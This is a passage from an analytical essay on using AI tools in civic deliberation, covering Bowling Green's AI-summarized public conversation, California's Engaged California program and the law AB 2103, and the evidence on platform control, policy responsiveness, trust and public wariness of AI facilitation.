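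Lukensmeyer is more impressed by how well the AI captured local context. She points to its finding that residents wanted Bowling Green to build its own identity instead of imitating Nashville, and doubts that ordinary sentiment analysis would have caught this. The theme is useful, but residents wrote the ideas, so the model probably only had to preserve a comparison they had already made.

Jigsaw says the report took minutes to generate, and local leaders estimated that it saved them 28 days of work on average. Nobody appears to have timed a team doing the same job by hand. In Jigsaw's survey, 90 percent of local leaders said they better understood what the community wanted, and 83 percent of participants said they expected a better plan. These answers show that people liked the exercise, but someone would have to compare the summary with the ideas it was based on to know whether it was accurate.

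Preparing for the conversation and working through its results took years. The county launched its planning initiative in 2023 and recruited about 100 local leaders, who formed eight volunteer groups. Organizers then talked to people in churches, mosques and living rooms and handed out material in several languages. In April 2026, more than a year after the conversation closed, BG2050 was still turning the results into planning language. Its staff sorted groups of ideas by whether they drew shared support, shared opposition or division, then matched them to sections of the county's 2027 comprehensive plan. The staff say this matching involves interpretation, and a committee that includes members of the volunteer groups reviews it.

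Doug Gorman, the county's elected executive, said riverfront redevelopment had emerged from the findings as a clear priority, and the county asked the federal government for money on that basis, according to Apolitical. Residents were less keen on branding their city an "AI capital".

### What AI could speed up

Most proposals to use language models in this way come from people other than Gilman. She has suggested more modest uses of AI, such as finding themes in Helsinki's youth surveys and comparing neighborhoods in Boston's service calls. She and Jacob do not recommend using AI in their accounts of Fort Collins or of what assemblies cost. Overney (2025), in *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication*, sees AI as a way to streamline the most demanding parts of community engagement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects language models to change public engagement and policymaking. A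 passage from the 2026 book *Reboot*, which The Living Library reprints, suggests that AI may finally let institutions hear, organize and act on public input at a new scale.

In a budget vote like New York's, a model could do much of the sorting. It could merge forty requests for the same playground, flag proposals that ask for running costs, and draft ballot descriptions in several languages. Delegates would have more time to visit sites and argue about which projects mattered. They would still need a city engineer to estimate the cost of a playground on a particular plot, and they might lose the understanding they get from reading their neighbors' suggestions one by one.

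AI can speed up less of an assembly's work. A model could draft invitations, translate during discussions, turn a technical report into a plain briefing and write a first draft of the recommendations. The briefing needs the most care, because whoever chooses the evidence can steer the result. Fort Collins gave that choice to a committee of residents, and a committee would have to check an AI-written briefing just as closely.

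Drawing names by lottery already takes very little time. Persuading people who never attend meetings to take part is harder, and in Bowling Green the organizers relied on people residents already trusted. Shortening the delegates' thirty hours together wouldn't help either, because during those hours they hear reasons they hadn't considered and can change their minds.

These tools also create new work for government. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A city needs someone who can question a supplier's summary and someone with the authority to act on it. Fort Collins publicly decided who had that authority, through a council decision and then a vote. In Warren County, the planning committee can still set aside an idea that 80 percent of voters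 liked.

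## The limits she names and the evidence on them

In their April 2025 essay, Russon Gilman and Jacob follow the claim that digital tools rebuild trust with several doubts. They ask who controls the platforms and the data, how input becomes policy, and whether residents learn what came of it. They also ask where sentiment mining ends and deliberation begins. Sentiment mining extracts attitudes from what people have written, without those people discussing the matter together. The claim about trust depends on the answers, because a tool can't show residents that their government is responsive unless the government responds to them.

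### Who controls the platform and its data

Russon Gilman partly answers this question in her other work. She wants cities to have permanent staff who can run the technology and officials to consult residents before adopting it. Neither step settles who should own a platform or what happens to thousands of comments when the contract ends.

Weinberg, who writes for Carnegie California, the Carnegie Endowment's program in the state, argues that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation. A firm can withdraw a product, change its terms or alter how the software ranks comments, and a city that relies on it has little recourse. He compares this to privatizing election infrastructure. Contracts often don't help much, he says, because an agency with few technical staff writes the specification, the vendor interprets it loosely, and officials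 waive their right to audit the algorithm or barely use it.

Cities do have alternatives. According to People Powered (2025), international foundations now look after Decidim and CONSUL, two open-source participation platforms, while many commercial suppliers have formed a trade alliance. But open code may cover only part of a process. The Warren County process, for instance, used Polis, which is open source, together with Google's Gemini, which is not. Anyone with the vote data can recalculate a Polis score by hand, but no formula exists for checking why Gemini put an idea under one heading rather than another.

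Engaged California, the state's online program for public deliberation, began as a pilot on recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires. AB 2103, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, gives the program a permanent legal basis from January 1, 2027. The law requires the state's Office of Data and Innovation to run the platform and report which technology it used for each deliberation and why. Agencies supporting a deliberation can use the personal information they collect for it only with people's consent. Outside organizations may help pay for a deliberation, but they can't choose the topic or take part. This last rule addresses one danger of relying on philanthropic money, which Gilman has said new models depend on.

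The law doesn't require open-source software, and it gives residents no say in the platform's design. The state may therefore run the process but still rent the platform, its most important part, from a company.

### How input becomes policy

Russon Gilman's general answer, which she argues in *Civic Power*, is that residents need power as well as a hearing. Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, makes a similar point about AI in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*. He writes that politicians sometimes misjudge what people want, but that they are unresponsive mainly because of how power is distributed. If officials have no incentive to do what residents ask, hearing them more accurately will change little, and it can even make things worse by giving a decision a "veneer of legitimacy".

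Suppose a council depends on developers for campaign money. A language model might show the council that 70 percent of comments oppose a new tower, and why. The council probably knew that already, and it can now say it listened even if it approves the tower.

Berliner thinks public input can be useful, such as when an agency wants to find problems it has missed or a city wants to resolve complaints. In such cases, he thinks the value of AI depends on what officials are trying to learn. Software can process large amounts of information efficiently, but some comments make sense only to a person who pays attention and knows the local context. He is answering other advocates of the technology. The Gilman he quotes is Nils Gilman, not Hollie Russon Gilman, as his opening paragraph shows.

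Even supporters of the tools concede much of this. In *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, Noveck writes that institutions have often designed consultations as public relations rather than real attempts to share power. Gordon's complaint that governments don't use the input they collect also fits Berliner's argument about incentives.

Engaged California gives some idea of what happens when a government does want to listen. In the fire pilot, more than 900 affected people posted over 1,300 comments and compared 19 policy options, according to an opinion article in the Miami Herald. The governor's office credits "thousands of local voices" in an announcement that appears in Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The two figures may cover different stages.

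The same article says the resulting plan is visibly shaping decisions to bury power lines, set fire-resistant building standards and speed up permits. A government might take these steps after a fire without consulting anyone. To show that participants had influence, the state would have to identify something it added, dropped or changed because of what they said. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, also treats the pilot as favorable evidence for state-led engagement. He is well placed to know, but Carnegie California is one of the state's partners in developing the program.

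In May 2026 the state opened the program to every resident, with AI as the subject, and it reported the results in October. The most popular themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people may use AI. One participant wanted companies to test their models for bias before release. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy and add to the state's existing framework. Its announcement lists several AI laws but no decision that the recommendations changed, though it is too early to judge their influence because the announcement came out the same day as the results.

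### What the new law obliges officials to do

A columnist who followed the pilot for democracy.community wrote that the pilot wouldn't be happening without Newsom's support. That dependence was a serious weakness, because a new governor could have let the program lapse. An analysis for the California Legislature lists continuity across administrations as a reason for AB 2103. The program's legal start date is days before Newsom leaves office.

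But the law doesn't guarantee that the state will hold any deliberations. The Speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the Senate or the Secretary of Government Operations must first select a topic. In addition, either the legislature must have set aside money for the program, a state body must pay from its discretionary funds, or the governor must have declared an emergency.

This partly answers Berliner's objection, because a leader who chooses a topic presumably wants to know something about it, and the topic must be one on which government can reasonably act. But the same leaders can avoid any subject they'd rather not hear about from the public, and the law gives residents no way to put a topic on the list themselves. Since before the AI essays, Gilman has asked for residents to have a say while the agenda is still open, and the law falls short of that.

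State agencies must help with outreach and provide information, but they don't have to adopt a recommendation or explain why they rejected it. The Assembly's final vote was 79 to 0. A bill that could have forced unwelcome decisions on lawmakers would probably have met more resistance.

Officials elsewhere have gone further. In Sonoma County, the supervisors agreed to be guided by the outcome of a citizens' assembly on the future of a fairground, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Such a promise is a risk for officials, because anyone can see later whether they broke it. It is also easier to make about one fairground than about a whole state's AI policy.

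A San Francisco Chronicle columnist disagrees. He finds most citizens' assemblies "underwhelming" because their designers keep them away from the realities of governing, and he prefers Engaged California because it takes up questions of bureaucracy and efficiency. His criticism is fair for assemblies whose reports no department has to read, but in Fort Collins the council adopted a modified version of the assembly's plan.

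### Hearing back, and the hope of trust

Gilman's clearest answer is the feedback loop, in which officials report back and explain their decisions. In the April essay, she and Jacob ask how officials will tell residents that their ideas had no effect on policy. Many consultations end this way, and officials have the least incentive to announce that outcome.

AB 2103 contains something close to a legal feedback loop. Each February, the Office of Data and Innovation must report the recommendations from the previous year's deliberations, whether earlier recommendations took effect, and whether they helped with the problem under discussion. This goes beyond what Gilman asks for, because an official could explain every decision without checking whether it worked. The report goes to the chair of the legislature's joint budget committee, but the law doesn't require anyone to send it to participants,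 who are unlikely to look for it among the committee's papers.

Weinberg suggests that organizers, working with independent auditors, use AI to compare recommendations with later laws and executive decisions, then publish the results on a dashboard. A model could find matches quickly, but it would have more trouble determining whether a recommendation caused a decision. If Los Angeles residents ask for power lines to be buried and a utility later buries them, the dashboard would record a match even if the utility had planned to do so before the consultation.

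Russon Gilman and Jacob hope that tools will rebuild trust, and this part of their case most needs evidence. In an interview with Data-Smart City Solutions, Russon Gilman makes the narrower claim that trust comes from a transparent process with real trade-offs, citing participatory budgeting and the redesign of parks and libraries in Philadelphia. A digital tool could support such a process, but it could just as easily collect comments for one with no trade-offs or visible result.

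Giving people more voice without making government respond can leave them more cynical than before. Sarah Hubbard and Darshan Goux report this lesson in the Ash Center's *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input*, drawing on a Canadian series of citizens' assemblies and two online platforms of the Obama administration, in which Gilman served. They consider institutional support and clear communication, both before and after, necessary for trust. On this view, a tool that makes it easier to speak also makes it more damaging for government not to answer, since more people will notice.

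Gordon reports that 27 percent of Americans trust the federal government, down from 33 percent in 2025, and argues that people trust messengers rather than information. He gives the example of Evanston, Illinois, which in 2022 obtained health data showing that life expectancy in the mostly Black Fifth Ward was 16 years below the city average. Before releasing the figures, the city invited residents to review them, question them and add what they knew about the neighborhood. Gordon says residents then became willing to work with the city instead of suspecting its motives.

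Evanston is one case, described by an advocate of this approach who gives no measurements of trust before and after. Still, it fits Gilman's narrower claim better than the broad one in the April essay. The city earned some goodwill by showing residents its evidence early, and this method would also have worked with printed figures.

### Who might stay away

A platform can't build trust with people who decline to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) report a survey experiment that tested whether the presence of AI puts people off. In February 2025 they questioned 1,850 adults in Germany from an online panel, with quotas to match the population by age, gender, region and education.

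Each respondent saw six tasks from a list of twelve, which included recruiting a balanced group, summarizing contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly assigned three of the six to AI and three to human facilitators. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part. They also answered five questions about the quality of the process, such as whether it was fair and whether they trusted it.

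When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower, compared with overall averages of 3.95 and 4.16. These effects are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, but the estimates are precise and chance is very unlikely to explain them.

The penalty also varied widely between people. For each extra point of concern about AI's risks, the penalty for interest grew by 0.13. If their other attitudes were average, someone two points more worried than average would show a penalty of about 0.56, and someone two points less worried would show almost none. People who saw more benefits in AI, used it more or attributed human qualities to it also showed smaller penalties.

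Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide". Organizers already struggle to attract people with little interest in politics. If they use AI, they may also lose people who distrust it, who aren't necessarily poorer or less educated. A lottery could produce a group that mirrors the city by age and income but contains too few skeptics of AI, and nobody would notice unless the organizers asked about attitudes to AI. The problem would be worst if the subject were AI itself, as it was in California in 2026.

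The respondents were particularly wary of AI that summarizes contributions or organizes arguments, the tasks its advocates most want it to do. They were about as comfortable with AI fact-checkers as with human ones.

These findings all concern an imagined event. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that in another study, people who had worked with an AI mediator preferred it to a human one, so experience may reduce the penalty. But people decide whether to attend before they have that experience. The results also come from one country at one time. Gordon cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 71 percent thought it made their personal information less secure. Neither question was about deliberation, but the answers suggest that American organizers should expect some reluctance.

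This complicates Russon Gilman and Jacob's claim that digital tools lower the barriers to taking part. An online platform that uses AI can help a nurse who works nights take part while discouraging a neighbor who dislikes AI. Bowling Green's nearly 8,000 participants show that many people will join a process that uses AI, but that number is not evidence about those who stayed away. Consulting residents beforehand, as Russon Gilman and Jacob recommend, would at least help a city learn which tasks people want humans to do.

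### Where sentiment mining ends

Some of Russon Gilman's examples are easy to classify. Boston's analysis of service calls isn't deliberation, because it extracts information from people who never discussed anything together. The Fort Collins delegates clearly deliberated, since they spent thirty hours hearing evidence and arguing over options. Engaged California is harder to classify because the California Office of Data and Innovation wants people to weigh in whenever it suits them and also wants in-depth, informed conversations. Someone can post a comment at a convenient time and never read a reply.

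While AB 2103 was still in the legislature, a writer involved in the program noted in democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California* that the bill didn't specify exactly what counts as deliberation, which left room to improve the process. The final law defines it as a structured dialogue in which a specified group discusses a set topic and arrives at recommendations that government can use. Requiring dialogue excludes pure sentiment mining. But participants don't have to hear opposing reasons, receive balanced information or have time to think, so a quick online exchange followed by a vote might qualify.

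One practical test is whether people's views change after they hear one another. The Carnegie Endowment describes a Stanford project that surveyed Californians and Texans before and after they deliberated about energy. Democrats became more favorable to nuclear power and Republicans more open to a carbon tax. A platform that records each opinion only once can't detect such a shift. Even when views do shift, that doesn't prove the discussion was good, because a slanted briefing could also move opinion.

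AI can also weaken a discussion while seeming to improve it. Weinberg gives the example of software that adapts background material to each participant's education. This helps a person who would otherwise be lost, but people in the same conversation may work from different facts. If officials use a model to process 50,000 responses in two days to meet a deadline, they get a tidy report but skip the slow review that helps people understand each other's reasons.

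### Keeping language models out of the decision

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suggest a boundary for such uses. They found researchers using language models for four tasks. A model can summarize what people wrote, or facilitate discussion by asking questions and keeping it on topic. It can also aggregate opinions into statements meant to win wide support, or represent individuals by predicting how they would judge a proposal they have never seen.

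Using AI to aggregate or represent people's views goes well beyond the analysis Gilman describes in Helsinki and Boston. In one project Lazar and Manuali discuss, researchers collected participants' statements and preferences, then had GPT-4 write new statements that it predicted people would like better. On abortion policy, 84 percent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. That is impressive as a description of their views, but a person can recognize their view in a statement without having defended it to anyone or agreed to be bound by it.

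Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because some steps in a democracy have value in themselves. Even if a model predicted every vote correctly, citizens would lose something by not voting. Lazar and Manuali also think that where power is unequal and people disagree deeply, a society needs fair and transparent procedures to settle its conflicts, and a model's output can't replace those procedures. They are more hopeful about using models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

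Gilman's position is compatible with most of this. In her Helsinki example, the software sorts opinions, but the teenagers decide. The boundary is less clear when a county committee reads an AI summary before writing its plan. The model hasn't decided anything, but the summary may determine which ideas the committee discusses. If it leaves out a minority's concern, people will still make the formal decision, but the decision will be worse. A strict reader of Lazar and Manuali might rule out this use of AI. It seems more practical to allow it where people can check the summary against the original comments, though Gilman doesn't say where she would set the limit.

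### Organized publics

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the discussion of AI and democracy has the wrong focus. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he summarizes a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han. They argue that many people in AI would prefer democracy without the politics, and that researchers concentrate on reasoned discussion and bodies chosen by lottery while paying too little attention to the parties, movements and associations in which people pursue their interests together.

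Farrell and Han argue that people mostly form their political views in groups, and that lasting groups make compromise possible. A union that expects to bargain with the same opponents next year has a reason to accept a partial loss this year. Members of a randomly chosen panel lack that reason because the panel disbands. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centers, child-care providers and rural organizers whose members keep negotiating over their different interests. The coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

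Rahman and Gilman already accept much of this criticism in *Civic Power*, since they want membership organizations that outlast a single campaign. Co-governance also stresses continuing arrangements. The criticism applies more to Gilman's later work on citizens' assemblies. The Fort Collins compromise still had to face a rival plan at the ballot, so the assembly was one stage in an ordinary political fight. An assembly can be valuable in that role, but this is a more modest claim than saying it can replace such fights.

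If Farrell and Han are right, cities should also ask how AI could help groups that residents already run. A tenants' association might use a language model to follow zoning proposals or prepare for a hearing. Gordon describes such a project in Dorchester, a Boston neighborhood where trust in local government is low. Community organizations there have gathered public data and information from local leaders that residents consider reliable, and plan to offer it through a neighborhood chatbot called On the Porch. The organizations choose the sources, so they control more of the tool than residents do when a city buys one. The chatbot had not launched when Gordon wrote in October 2026. Once it launches, the organizations will still need a way to make city hall act on what residents learn from it.
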